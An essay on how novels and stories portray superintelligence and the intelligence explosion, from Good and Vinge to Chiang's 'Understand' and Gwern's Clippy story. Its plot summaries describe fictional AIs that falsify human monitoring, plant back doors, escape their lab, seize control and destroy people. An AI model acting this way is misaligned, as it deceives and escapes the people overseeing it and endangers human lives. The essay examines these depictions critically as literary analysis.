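# Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion in fiction and popular writing

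## What an intelligence explosion is and why it is hard to tell as a story

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI systems, each step making the next faster, until they produce a superintelligence, a mind that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Mathematicians described both ideas in the 1950s and 1960s. Novelists, film-makers and popular writers have since tried to turn them into stories, with mixed results, because the process makes it hard to use much of what storytellers normally rely on.

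### Good's argument and Vinge's singularity

The worry about machines cleverer than people is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces it to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that even if people kept thinking machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at the right moments, they ought to feel "greatly humbled" as a species. Turing also expected the machines to surpass people before long and eventually take control, as Muehlhauser notes in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, supplied the argument for why this might happen explosively.

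Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He added that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and that "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously" (reprinted in the flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964*).

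An earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), has more of the detail a novelist would want. Good imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then, for a small percentage more, one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. After that, he expected medicine and other pressing fields to advance by "giant strides every month", with machines doing the hardest science and people in a supporting role. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

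The argument's weak point is the size of each step. Even if a machine can design a better one, the successor may be only slightly better or take a long time to design, and if each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may slow to a halt. Good recognized this problem. In 1962 he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with machines that were "merely fantastically useful", though he thought it "odds on" that no ceiling exists. His editor raised a separate doubt in brackets, that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good AI would need a very long time to make headway.

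Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the subject its most famous word, "singularity". In the Lightspeed interview *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled first using it on a panel at an AI conference in 1982. He was thinking of a black hole, from which an observer can get very little information. Vinge (1993) developed the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He used the word to mean the point beyond which people cannot foresee events because smarter minds are driving them. John von Neumann had used it decades earlier for accelerating technology in general, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come through AI, but could also come from computer networks becoming superhumanly intelligent,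 people merging with their computers, or biologists improving the brain.

An intelligence explosion is a process in which machines improve their own intelligence, while the singularity is the point beyond which humans can't foresee what will happen. Popular writing often treats the two as the same, but a single superhuman mind that never improved itself might be enough to bring about the singularity. Takeoff is the course of an intelligence explosion over time, from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It can be slow, taking years or decades, or fast. Vinge leaned towards a fast takeoff and thought the world could be in its "Post-Human era" within a month or two of the first awakening, or even a day or two.

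### All the doublings in twenty-four months

Suppose that in a fast takeoff a single number can measure ability, its first doubling takes twelve months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings then take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 12 ÷ (1 − ½) = 24 months.

| Doubling | How long it takes | Months since the start | Ability (start = 1) |
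|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 | 2 |
| 2nd | 6 months | 18 | 4 |
| 3rd | 3 months | 21 | 8 |
| 4th | 6 weeks | 22.5 | 16 |
| 5th | 23 days | 23.25 | 32 |
| 10th | 17 hours | 23.98 | 1,024 |
| 20th | 1 minute | just under 24 | about 1 million |

After *t* months, ability stands at 24 ÷ (24 − *t*) times its starting value, and at month 24 the formula has no answer. That is a singularity in the mathematical sense, which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* explains as a point where a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results. Ordinary exponential growth has no such point. If every doubling took twelve months, ability would be four times its starting value after two years and would still be finite on any later date. The outcome depends on how much shorter each doubling is than the one before. If each took nine tenths as long as the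 last, instead of half, the series would take 120 months. Nothing physical doubles forever, so the final rows of the table are not a forecast, but they show how much of the change comes at the end. Three months in, a week adds about one per cent. The last week begins with ability at roughly a hundred times its starting value and contains every doubling after that.

Curves of this kind, including Ray Kurzweil's charts, have brought the idea to a large public. But they do not show who notices the change, what that person can do about it, or what an ordinary day in month 21 is like. Every hospital nurse might be able to tell that the machines are eight times better than they were, or only a dozen engineers might know, from test results they are not allowed to discuss. Someone may have the authority to switch the machines off, but Vinge thought this would not help much, because each advance in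 automation brings such an economic or military advantage that forbidding it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also suspected that the event might surprise even the researchers involved, and he wrote them a line of dialogue: "But all our previous models were catatonic! We were just tweaking some parameters...." The line conveys a speaker, a workplace and rising panic, which a reader could not get from the table.

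### What the writer is up against

An author cannot think of what a much smarter mind would think of. In his Lightspeed interview, Vinge said that a time traveller could bring Mark Twain into the twenty-first century and explain it to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. A novelist writing about a superintelligence is in the goldfish's position. Later writers summarised this as "Vinge's law", the rule that a character cannot be significantly smarter than the author. Anyone who could predict every move of a champion chess program could play as well as it does, yet even a beginner can predict that it will win. Similarly, a novelist can state that the machine gets what it aims for, but cannot work out the plan it would use.

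A mind that is superhuman only in speed is easier to write about. Vinge separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which would be different in kind, and asked whether a thousand years of thinking by a speeded-up dog would add up to any human insight. A novelist can portray the weak sort by spending months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, as Larry Niven, another science fiction writer, has observed. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence described the weak sort, but that the strong sort was the better guide to what would come. If he was right, stories about the weak sort are less informative about the future, even though they are easier to write.

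An intelligence explosion is also hard to tell as a story because the decisive events may be too fast or too hidden for anyone to witness. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that nobody could hold such a prisoner for long. The prisoner gets through a year of thought in about 32 seconds of the jailers' time, so a story told from the jailers' side could not show the escape being planned. Human observers might not see much even if they could slow events down, because the work goes on inside computers, and Good supposed that the machines would devise their own way of communicating with one another.

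Superintelligence also makes suspense hard to sustain. A thriller needs an uncertain outcome, and there is little doubt who would win a contest between humanity and a mind that surpasses it as much as people surpass goldfish. Writers commonly solve this by giving the machine a weakness, such as a power switch within reach or a logical paradox it cannot survive. This restores the suspense, but by making the machine beatable, the story no longer conveys how far a superintelligence would surpass people.

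Both readers and experts give the machine human motives. Half joking, Good worried in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, and he pictured the first American and Russian machines meeting at a summit conference and deciding to merge. The usual technical worry is misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Such a system can do harm without hatred or ambition. Vinge suggested that a creature built from scratch might be far more benign than an amplified human, whose mind would still have its core of "fang and talon". Villains are easier to write, and stories about them may leave readers believing that malice is the main danger.

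### Campbell's letter

Vinge ran into the problem of writing a smarter-than-human character while he was still in high school. According to *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024), he wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, during his senior year, and it was published four years later. He first planned to write about a human with computer-enhanced intelligence, but his younger sister persuaded him to make the character a chimpanzee. The Alexandrian, a review site, describes the animal's gift as a search engine connected directly to its brain and loaded with the files of the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the FBI. The site also notes that Vinge carefully limited both the hero and the technology. A chimpanzee enhanced this much still thinks at a level human readers can follow.

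Vinge thought the important story was the sequel, about the first amplified human, but he never wrote it. He once tried something similar and sent it to John W. Campbell, the influential editor of *Analog*. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Vinge told the anecdote in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* and concluded that a writer should keep supermen offstage, or deal with them while they are children (as Wilmar Shiras did in *Children of the Atom*) or in disguise (as Campbell himself did in "The Idealists"). He added an option Campbell had never mentioned to him, which was to deal with the superman once he is senile, as an episode of the television comedy *Quark* did. Each option reduces what the author has to produce on the page. A child does not have his full powers yet, a senile superman has lost them, and one in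 disguise behaves like everybody else for most of the story. A superman kept offstage need not speak at all, though the reader then has to take his brilliance on trust.

Vinge had extrapolated one technology in a straightforward way and found himself "precipitated over an abyss", and he thought the same would happen to any writer who created an intelligence greater than their own. He wrote that the best they could do was to "creep up on the Singularity, and hang ten at its edge", a surfing term for standing with all ten toes over the nose of the board. His own novels mostly follow this advice. Other writers have tried what Campbell declared impossible, some by making the growing mind the narrator.

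### Other ways round, and a dissent

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists further strategies. One is to show the change in animals, as James White did in "The Conspirators" (1954), where a cat and assorted rodents become intelligent before the human characters do. A similar strategy is to show people whom the change passes by, such as those of low intelligence in Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954) and those immune to the biological transformation in Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985). Charles Stross set *Singularity Sky* (2003) well after its singularity, so his characters live among the consequences. Frank Herbert had the society of *Dune* (1965) ban thinking machines long before the novel opens, which avoids the problem.

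Some authors stop before takeoff. The Encyclopedia's examples include Warwick Collins's *Computer World* (1993) and David Marusek's *Counting Heads* (2005), where the drama comes from the stress of what is approaching. This preserves the suspense because nothing unbeatable has appeared yet, but the reader never sees what was approaching. Authors who go past that point often choose a central character who is atypical of the new world and whom today's readers can feel for. Masaki Yamada used a far-future avatar of Ada Lovelace in *Ada* (1994), and Paul Melko used a group mind of five teenagers in *Singularity's Ring* (2008).

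Vinge wrote in 1993 that writers of technically minded science fiction increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". For a time, many of the genre's top writers were unwilling to speculate more than twenty years ahead, according to Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*. The near future was difficult too, Vinge told Locus, because a novelist who writes about it risks having "actual events eat your lunch". The novelist Jo Walton, writing for Reactor, noted that Stross had called the singularity "the turd in the punchbowl" of writing about the future, but she thought her colleagues had restricted themselves needlessly. To her the singularity was a lovely science fiction idea, like Ursula Le Guin's Gethenians, who have a gender only once a month, and nobody concludes from the Gethenians that other writers must give up gendered species. Walton is surely right that a novel doesn't have to be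 a forecast. Her point is less help to a writer who believes that an intelligence explosion may really happen and wants readers to feel it, since that writer cannot simply pick another idea.

How opaque the wall looks also depends on the observer. A friend of Vinge's who worked in robotics accepted all his claims except that the future would be unintelligible. The friend said it would make sense to anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", as he intended to do. Fiction can follow a character whose intelligence increases in this way, such as an upload (a human mind copied into a computer and run there), or it can stay with a bystander who understands less every week. So the question to ask of any such story is how the superintelligence is related to the viewpoint character, the person through whose perceptions the author tells it. The superintelligence may be that person's enemy,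 employee or lover, something known only through rumours from another continent, or the narrator.

Works also differ in how they show the growth. A novelist may expand the narrator's vocabulary or show a family falling behind its own children. A scenario is a dated, step-by-step account of one possible future, offered as a forecast, a warning or a recommendation. Its writer can give the numbers month by month, but then has to find a way to bring people back into the story.

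The last question is whether these stories change what their audience believes. Psychologists call absorption in a story narrative transportation, and their studies link it to changes in belief, so it is reasonable to hope that stories can persuade readers. But prizes, sales and admiring comments only show that people liked a story. To find out whether it changed their beliefs, researchers have to question readers before and after, or compare them with people who never read it.

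## Vernor Vinge's novels, which keep superintelligence at a distance

In two of his novels, Vinge followed his own advice to stop at the edge of the singularity. *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) is set after the singularity, so the characters can only investigate it. *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) places it in a remote part of the galaxy, and a law of physics keeps superhuman minds out of the regions where most of the story happens.

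Vinge explained why he needed such devices in a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke for Strange Horizons. He liked hard science fiction, which tries to respect known science, and he also liked stories with the grand sweep of Olaf Stapledon's. The two tastes conflicted because interstellar empires, and even interplanetary ones, now looked to him like events of a post-human era, and neither he nor his audience was post-human. One solution was a disaster large enough to push civilisation back to technology that a writer can describe. He thought readers could often spot where a hard science fiction author had kept superhuman minds offstage, or constrained them somehow, to keep the story about "human-size characters".

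### Three hundred people on an empty Earth

The plot of *Marooned in Realtime* depends on "bobbles", impenetrable mirrored spheres inside which time stops. Vinge introduced them in *The Peace War* (1984). Someone who enters a bobble set for a thousand years comes out a thousand years later and no older. According to the blog essay *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), the travellers who emerged after 2250 found Earth's cities deserted and in ruins. Fifty million years later, about 300 people are left. Yelén and Marta Korolev, a couple with advanced technology, are gathering them into one settlement in the hope of restarting the human race.

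Someone then murders Marta by leaving her behind to die of old age. The settlers travel forward together in bobbles, waiting for stragglers to emerge. According to Fantasy Book Cafe's *Marooned in Realtime* review, the killer breaks into the controlling computers and starts a hundred-year jump while Marta is still outside. She lives for another forty years as the only person on the planet. Yelén turns to Wil Brierson, a former policeman who is in the far future only because a criminal bobbled him. *Murder in deep time* (Walton, 2009) explains that Brierson's son later wrote a series of books with his father as the detective, so everyone born afterwards wrongly believes he was a famous sleuth.

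The murder resembles the larger mystery on a small scale. In both cases people disappeared during an interval that the survivors skipped, and the survivors have to work out what happened from what remains. Nobody left a diary of the singularity, but Marta left one of her years alone, which Walton considers both the key to the crime and the reason the book is so re-readable. Marta's forty years also give the reader some idea of how much can happen while others stand still. The settlers are frozen inside a sphere while she lives out her life, which is roughly how people would look to a mind running very fast.

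The survivors call the larger event the Extinction, and each has a favorite theory about its cause. The *Introduction* to *Singularities* (2013), a scholarly book on science fiction, lists alien invasion, ecological crisis and nuclear war among these theories. One character argues for a singularity in a speech about trends. Almost every measure of progress had grown exponentially for two thousand years, the speaker says, and by 2200 people could increase human intelligence itself. By the middle of that century they could probably achieve any goal that anyone could state without contradiction. Fifty years later people would still have had goals, but not ones that the speaker or the listeners could understand.

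Readers disagree about whether this settles the matter. The *Introduction* treats it as the only remaining explanation. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* calls it the hypothesis Vinge seems to favour but never confirms. In a reader's review, *Marooned in Realtime*, BigEnk (2025) says no one is sure whether the cause was war, aliens or a singularity. The uncertainty suits the subject, because if transcendence is beyond human understanding, a detective has no evidence after fifty million years of erosion that would distinguish it from a massacre.

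### Those who left last

Vinge conveys the acceleration through the travellers' departure dates. Each remembers an ordinary life, but the lives stop resembling one another as the dates approach the end. Tunc Blumenthal, the last to leave, left in 2210. A Goodreads (2024) reviewer recalls that he had been working for a small family firm that made antimatter by the kiloton on the surface of the sun. The firm's small size shows that such work was no longer a project for governments. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* adds that only two years later, a slightly more intelligent population found such engineering boring.

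A reader who commented on Walton's review recalled another example, but warned that the details might be wrong. One couple, certain that catastrophe was coming, spent their life savings on the best equipment available and went into their bobble. A second couple left a few months later with supplies from a neighbourhood store, as if they were going camping for the weekend. The second couple's gear was vastly superior, and the first couple hated them for it. Their ordinary envy shows how fast technology was improving.

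The settlement divides into "low-techs" and "high-techs", according to how late people left. A reviewer on Bookrastinating's *Marooned in Real Time* page observes that the gap between them is smaller than it first appears. Even the high-techs, who have antimatter, missed the event and can explain it little better than Brierson can.

### From a year to five milliseconds

*A Fire Upon the Deep* shows an intelligence explosion, but Vinge covers it in a short prologue, which begins, "How to explain? How to describe? Even the omniscient viewpoint quails." The reader essay *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* interprets this as Vinge himself wondering how an all-knowing narrator can describe godlike minds.

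Vinge (1992) then describes a dim red star with a single planet. An archive under the planet's surface dropped off the galaxy's networks perhaps five billion years ago. "Archaeologist programmers" from a human civilisation called Straum have come to study it, bringing families and schools. They expect to stay one to five years, learn a secret or two that will make Straum rich, and sell the location. They joke about the curse of the mummy's tomb and take care to use their own computers. They tell themselves that the archive is only a library, neither alive nor able to act.

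The archive contains recipes, though, and the researchers follow them to build a local network faster than anything at home, then use further recipes to modify it. Within a year the network has outgrown human intelligence, almost without the humans realising. Early on, the researchers had followed a suggestion in the archive to do without supply ships as a safety precaution, so nobody has visited for six months. The new mind falsifies the researchers' camera feeds and messages from home until it is ready to act.

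The reader learns this from two "ghosts", software copies of two researchers, Sjana and Arne. The copies appeared weeks earlier, when the team started running programs at the level of a human self. They hide in corners of the network and know far more than the humans do, but still talk like people. One remarks that the evil is barely three days old. They watch the real Sjana and Arne plotting in an airless tunnel with their helmets touching, and decide to plot as well.

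From here the units of time get shorter. "Days passed", and to the growing mind each hour is longer than all the time before. The researchers, believing that they have disguised their plans, put their children into cold sleep aboard a freighter and refit a frigate. Then the hours shrink to minutes and the minutes to seconds, and each second is as long as all the time before. If "long" refers to how much thinking the machine does, then it first does as much in an hour as in its whole previous history, so the total doubles every hour. Later the total doubles every second, which is 3,600 times as often.

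Both ships take off with almost half the humans aboard. The Blight, as people elsewhere will call the new mind, has humoured the escape until now. But then it searches the humans' oldest databases and finds an inventory entry for a quantum data container, loaded onto the frigate a hundred hours earlier. The Blight abandons its orderly schedule and within ten seconds changes more than a human civilisation does in ten thousand years.

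The frigate is three seconds from its first faster-than-light jump, and the Blight has only a communications laser, too weak to melt steel at that range. It plays the beam over the hull until the light hits a sensor that reports faults in the star drive. The ship cannot ignore this sensor if it is to jump, and the signal opens a back door that the Blight installed earlier. The Blight gets aboard and shuts down the computers, but it cannot stop the drive, which is less than five milliseconds from discharging, and the frigate explodes. Far away the clumsy freighter makes its own jump, and the Blight scarcely notices. The units of time then lengthen again, to minutes and hours, because even this mind has to wait for ships and transmitters to be built.

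Vinge was uneasy about writing from the machine's point of view. In a working note on the manuscript he wrote, "I really don't want to have a Blight PoV -- too bad!" He gave the Blight a list of feelings, among them elation, horror and suspicion, with a warning that they are both more and less than a human might feel. A patient reader can still follow everything the Blight does. It checks a database, notices an anomaly and looks for a way into a ship. In Vinge's terms this is weak superhumanity, which differs from human thought only in speed. He has the narrator assert strong superhumanity but doesn't show it.

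### The Zones of Thought

After the prologue, Vinge needed several hundred pages in which people's choices matter, so he made intelligence depend on location in the galaxy. EBSCO's reference entry describes the galaxy's regions as nested shells, shaped roughly like a child's toy top. They run outwards from the centre as follows.

| Zone | What minds are possible | Faster-than-light travel |
|---|---|---|
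| Unthinking Depths | Nothing as intelligent as a human | No |
| Slow Zone, which contains Earth | Human-level minds | No |
| Beyond | Advanced civilisations, but no superintelligence | Yes |
| Transcend | The "Powers", minds like gods | Yes |

The table follows Vinge's account in his Lightspeed interview. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction differs in its entry *Vinge, Vernor*, which allows superhuman AIs in the Beyond. The archive's planet lies just inside the Transcend, which is why the recipes could work.

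Vinge told Lightspeed that the Zones rest on a "magical assumption", and he told Strange Horizons that they were a "gimmick" that let him finely adjust the limits on progress. They allowed him to put a singularity, starships and slower-than-light travel in the same universe at the same time, rather than having to arrange them as stages in history. In his introduction to the 2020 edition, John Clute identifies a forerunner in Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave*, where the solar system drifts out of a region that has been dulling every brain in it. Vinge replaced Anderson's single escape with permanent regions that ships can travel between in either direction.

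The freighter therefore flees downwards and lands close to the Slow Zone, on the world of the Tines, doglike animals that reach human intelligence only in packs. The Tines kill the adults, and two children end up with rival factions. *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (Brown, 2017) describes the other half of the plot. Ravna Bergsndot, a human librarian in the Beyond, joins a rescue mission because the wreck may hold a countermeasure to the Blight. She travels with two plantlike traders and Pham Nuwen, a man whom a Power called Old One uses as a sort of human terminal.

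In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, an essay for the 1993 annotated electronic edition, Vinge says that the children's story went smoothly from the start but Ravna's was "enormously difficult". In the first version she was a secret agent working against a warlike Straum, and he wrote a long stretch of this before deciding it was too weak. Making Pham a man who has been part of a Power gave Vinge "a direct witness" to the nature of the Powers and a romance he felt able to describe. Pham also solves a good part of Campbell's problem, since readers can learn about a god from him without having to follow the god's thoughts.

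### What the distance costs

Vinge keeps superintelligence credible by never requiring people to outthink it. Writers often give a machine a convenient weakness, but Vinge explains why the humans can fool the Blight in the prologue. The Blight discovers that it has blind spots, "carefully installed from the beginning", and that the humans did not put them there. Something as powerful as the Blight prepared its defeat long ago, and people only carry the antidote and fight over it. In *Marooned in Realtime* no superintelligence appears, so Vinge doesn't have to make one convincing. Brierson can solve his case and, according to a wiki article on the novel, seize the embryo bank and birthing equipment that make it possible to restore the human race.

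Vinge's novels give very little space to the intelligence explosion. In *Marooned in Realtime*, the characters know of it only by hearsay, and the Bookrastinating reviewer thought that the book's real question, what it would be like to have missed the singularity, becomes clear only in the last third. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, it is over before most of the people present can react. Cameras on the frigate's bridge record widening eyes and the beginning of a scream. This may be an accurate picture of a very fast takeoff from the victims' side, but nobody gets to argue about whether to stop, so a reader learns little about how such a decision might go.

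The Zones also ask readers to set aside more than the bobbles do. A bobble keeps characters from witnessing the singularity but leaves it as powerful as Vinge believed it would be. A reader on BookWyrm's page for *Across Realtime*, which includes *Marooned in Realtime*, reports that Vinge's afterword claimed overwhelming evidence that such an event was coming, though he doubted that everybody would vanish so cleanly. The Zones change the outcome, because Ravna and Pham have a chance only where the novel's physics prevents a superintelligence from functioning at full strength, and no known law does that. Readers who finish the book feeling that brave people could cope with a Blight feel that way because of this gimmick. *Marooned in Realtime* is closer to what Vinge expected, even though it shows less of superintelligence.

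### Prizes, reviews and readers since 2024

Reviewers split over *Marooned in Realtime* when it appeared. Kirkus Reviews (1986) called it "Easily Vinge's best work" and praised its mixture of technology and murder mystery. Publishers Weekly judged that "As a mystery, this is a bust", largely because only a few characters were more than stick figures. The book was nominated for a Hugo, one of the field's main honours. One of Walton's commenters wrote in 2009 that no other murder method had ever disturbed them as much. A book that can make readers shudder at Marta's forty years is hardly cold, though the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds Vinge's "usual coldness" in the background to the story.

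*A Fire Upon the Deep* won the 1993 Hugo jointly with Connie Willis's *Doomsday Book*. In a New York Times review quoted by Tor Publishing Group, Gerald Jonas said it gave him the thrill he had felt as a boy when he wrote out his address from a Bronx street to the universe. Brown read it in his late thirties and felt twelve again. These responses concern the size of the setting at least as much as the superintelligence. Clute does discuss the awakening. In 1992 he and other readers read the opening pages with apprehension and some exhilaration, but by 2020 he felt "a dread resignation".

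Vinge died on 20 March 2024, having published almost no fiction after 2011. Readers still find both books. On Goodreads' quotes pages for the two novels, *A Fire Upon the Deep* had 66,417 ratings averaging 4.13 out of 5 in December 2025, and *Marooned in Realtime* had 6,060 averaging 4.10 in March 2026. The scores come from people who chose to read the books, many of them long before his death, and don't measure whether anyone came to expect a singularity. The BookWyrm reader, apparently writing after Vinge died, could not say whether he was right about a singularity and was "just sad he won't be around to find out".

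## The growing mind as narrator in "Understand" and Gwern's Clippy story

Campbell told Vinge that nobody could write the story of an amplified human, though Daniel Keyes had already come close with "Flowers for Algernon" (1959). It consists of progress reports by Charlie Gordon, a factory janitor with an IQ of 68. Surgeons have made a mouse, Algernon, unusually clever, and Charlie is their first human patient. He heads his early entries "progris riport". Some weeks after the operation he discovers punctuation and scatters it through his sentences before learning how to use it. Soon he writes correctly, and then in the technical prose of a researcher. He uses his new ability to prove that it will not last, and then Algernon dies and Charlie's misspellings return.

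In "Flowers for Algernon," readers can see Charlie's intelligence rise and fall in his spelling and syntax, often before he notices it himself. The method works because Charlie starts well below the reader's level, and Keyes could write every level of English on the way up. Only a few pages cover the peak, when Charlie has outgrown his doctors. If a narrator starts at the reader's level, the story soon needs English that the author cannot write.

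### Four ampoules of hormone K

The narrator of "Understand" (1991), by the American science fiction writer Ted Chiang, is Leon Greco, a freelance designer in Boston who nearly drowns in icy water and suffers severe brain damage. According to SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, a new drug called hormone K repairs the damage, and a check-up then shows that his memory and test scores have risen sharply. *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand*, an informal essay on the philosophy archive PhilArchive, observes that Greco doesn't yet feel any smarter. He can recall fourteen digits, but the ability seems to be something that happens to him.

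The head neurologist, Dr. Shea, invites Greco into a study. Greco reads up on the hormone and, as SuperSummary quotes him, wonders, "is there a plateau, or will additional dosages of the hormone cause further increases?" Good had asked a similar question about whether machine intelligence had a ceiling. Greco takes more injections to find out. He surpasses the specialists who test him, each of whom bends the results to fit a favourite theory of intelligence. One examiner works for the CIA and sets him strategic problems, such as how to mobilise people against a coal-burning power plant.

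Greco escapes from his observers and obtains a fourth ampoule. When the doctors try to lure him back by warning of a side effect, he knows they are lying. He plants a program in the motor vehicle department's computer to replace his photograph whenever anyone requests it, then tells his pursuers what he has done. As he intended, they take this for an arrogant boast and misjudge him. The fourth injection causes convulsions in which he bites his tongue bloody and tears out some of his hair. Afterwards he can watch his own mind at work, and he learns physical skills in two or three attempts.

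Existing languages now hold him back. "I'm designing a new language," he says, in a passage that the blog post *Chiang on Language* reproduces from an interview with Chiang. Then five of his stocks fall at once, and the companies' initials are an anagram of GRECO. The signal comes from Reynolds, another patient enhanced by the hormone, and the two men arrange to meet in Reynolds's apartment in Philadelphia.

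Greco wants knowledge for its beauty. He has found that a human brain cannot support the fully self-knowing mind he hopes to become, so he plans to release a burst of inventions until somebody can build what he needs. But Reynolds wants to make the world better, and he intends to enhance a few helpers and deal with any who become a threat. They exchange discoveries, fail to agree and attack each other's nervous systems. Reynolds wins by speaking the word "Understand", which prompts Greco to connect clues that Reynolds planted earlier. The pattern they form destroys Greco's mind.

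Greco bears ordinary people no malice, but he is dangerous because they don't matter to him. This is closer to the technical worry about misaligned AI than most stories about evil computers are. Both men are superhuman, yet their aims still differ. But "Understand" is only partly a story about an intelligence explosion, because human chemists designed the hormone and each leap comes from another dose of it. Greco plans to take the step that Good described, in which the improved mind builds a better one, but he dies before he can carry it out.

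### A conversation of twelve words

Chiang mostly summarises Greco's superhuman thinking rather than showing it. Greco reports that physics "admits of a lovely unification", but he gives no equation. He is writing a poem that he compares to *Finnegans Wake* multiplied by Ezra Pound's *Cantos*, but he never quotes a line. Chiang also describes Greco's discussion with Reynolds in Philadelphia without giving the words they use. Reynolds opens with five words that sum up a revolutionary insight into sociology, and Greco answers with seven, four describing how his own version differs and three stating a consequence that is far from obvious.

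Specific details would show that Chiang is less intelligent than his narrator, and in one place they nearly do. Greco explains that each line of his poem contains new words, which he makes by putting existing words through the declensions of another language. James Joyce had already done this in *Finnegans Wake*, as *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* points out. The notes also consider the opposite approach, printing pages of gibberish, but reject it because a genius addressing ordinary people would not be so rude.

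Chiang shows Greco's growing intelligence partly through vocabulary. The early scenes have plain hospital dialogue, and the prose becomes denser and more abstract with each dose. Thomas Disch had tried something similar in *Camp Concentration* (1968), the journal of a prisoner whose intelligence rises during an experiment, but Disch's narrator is a published poet with an IQ of 160 from the start. Chiang also uses comparisons that readers can check against their own experience. Greco works out how light reflects from a pair of interlocking gears for an advertisement while chatting with an old friend about going to the cinema. Most people could do only one of these at a time, so they can judge how far he has come. After the fourth dose, he compares his former loves and miseries to those of childhood, and any adult can imagine outgrowing adult feelings in the same way.

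Until Reynolds appears, the only evidence for Greco's genius is Greco's own word, and a deluded man might have written much the same account. Reynolds is an equal who can surprise, correct and beat him. When Greco tries to burst the blood vessels in Reynolds's brain, Reynolds works out what is happening and stops it within a second. Readers who cannot follow the two men's reasoning can still see who wins. But they know Reynolds only through Greco's narration, so he makes Greco's claims more vivid without independently confirming them.

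It matters more whether readers believe Greco's claim that Reynolds is fit to rule than whether they believe in the unwritten physics. Greco concedes that ordinary people might think Reynolds a tyrant, but says this is only because they mistake him for one of themselves, and that his judgement "is optimal in questions of their affairs". Readers cannot check this, because Chiang cannot show superhuman political judgement any more than he can show the equation. A reader who accepts the claim on trust has accepted a case for benevolent dictatorship.

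### The model that read about Clippy

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who often writes about machine learning, published *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* in 2022. The title refers to Clippy, the animated paperclip that used to interrupt Microsoft Office users with offers of help, and to a well-known thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips. Gwern tells the story in the third person but, like Chiang, he stays close to the growing mind. The only recurring human is a researcher at a company called MoogleBook, who appears mostly in brackets.

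In Gwern's story, a reviewer has asked a researcher for error bars, so he repeats an experiment called HQU, an evolutionary search for better learning programs, and goes out for the night. One version happens to improve faster than the rest and acquires the concept of being an agent in a world. Its training data include an old web page on which an evil AI called Clippy discusses seizing power. His employer, MoogleBook, has censored the data, but its list of forbidden terms apparently left out "paperclip". HQU predicts text by working out who might be speaking, and it notices that Clippy's situation matches its own, so it assigns a probability of 0.001 per cent to being Clippy.

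A one in 100,000 chance that it is Clippy is enough to sway HQU because HQU maximises reward. It imagines Clippy taking control of the computers and setting its own reward as high as it likes. If that reward is more than 100,000 times what HQU could otherwise expect, acting like Clippy is the better bet. The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs everything else. HQU starts to favour actions that Clippy would take, notices this, and counts it as evidence that it is Clippy. The probability reaches 0.1 per cent and then rises by "1 log odds" an hour. If Gwern means natural logarithms, the odds multiply by about 2.7 every hour and would be even in about seven hours.

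The evidence is weaker than HQU thinks. An AI that was not Clippy but accepted the wager would behave the same way, so the behaviour hardly distinguishes between the two. But a system that predicts its own next action and then performs it can make a bad inference come true. In the plot, the stories people have written about AI are one cause of the disaster, and researchers have since tested whether such texts affect models.

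The section headings lengthen, whereas in Vinge's prologue to *A Fire Upon the Deep* the units of time shrink.

| Heading | The model | The researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Second | The experiment begins | Grumbles about the reviewer |
| 1 Minute | Trains on a wide range of tasks | Goes out drinking |
| 1 Hour | Makes a lucky improvement that compounds | Does not appear |
| 1 Day | Decides it may be Clippy and copies itself out | Wakes anxious, then oversleeps |
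| 1 Week | Spreads to a billion devices and trains a far better successor | Loses money on cryptocurrency, has a paper accepted, quarrels online |
| 1 Month | Launches the remaining nuclear missiles | Does not appear |
| 1 Year, 1 Decade, 1 Century | No text | No text |

Most of the story falls under "1 Day" and "1 Week", and Gwern divides the week into days as events come faster. The researcher's cryptocurrency becomes worthless because the model has robbed it, and he quarrels online because the model has set everyone quarrelling, but he never connects any of this with his experiment. By Tuesday he has disappeared from the story. Gwern answers Campbell with three empty headings, writing almost nothing about what the successor does once it is fully in control.

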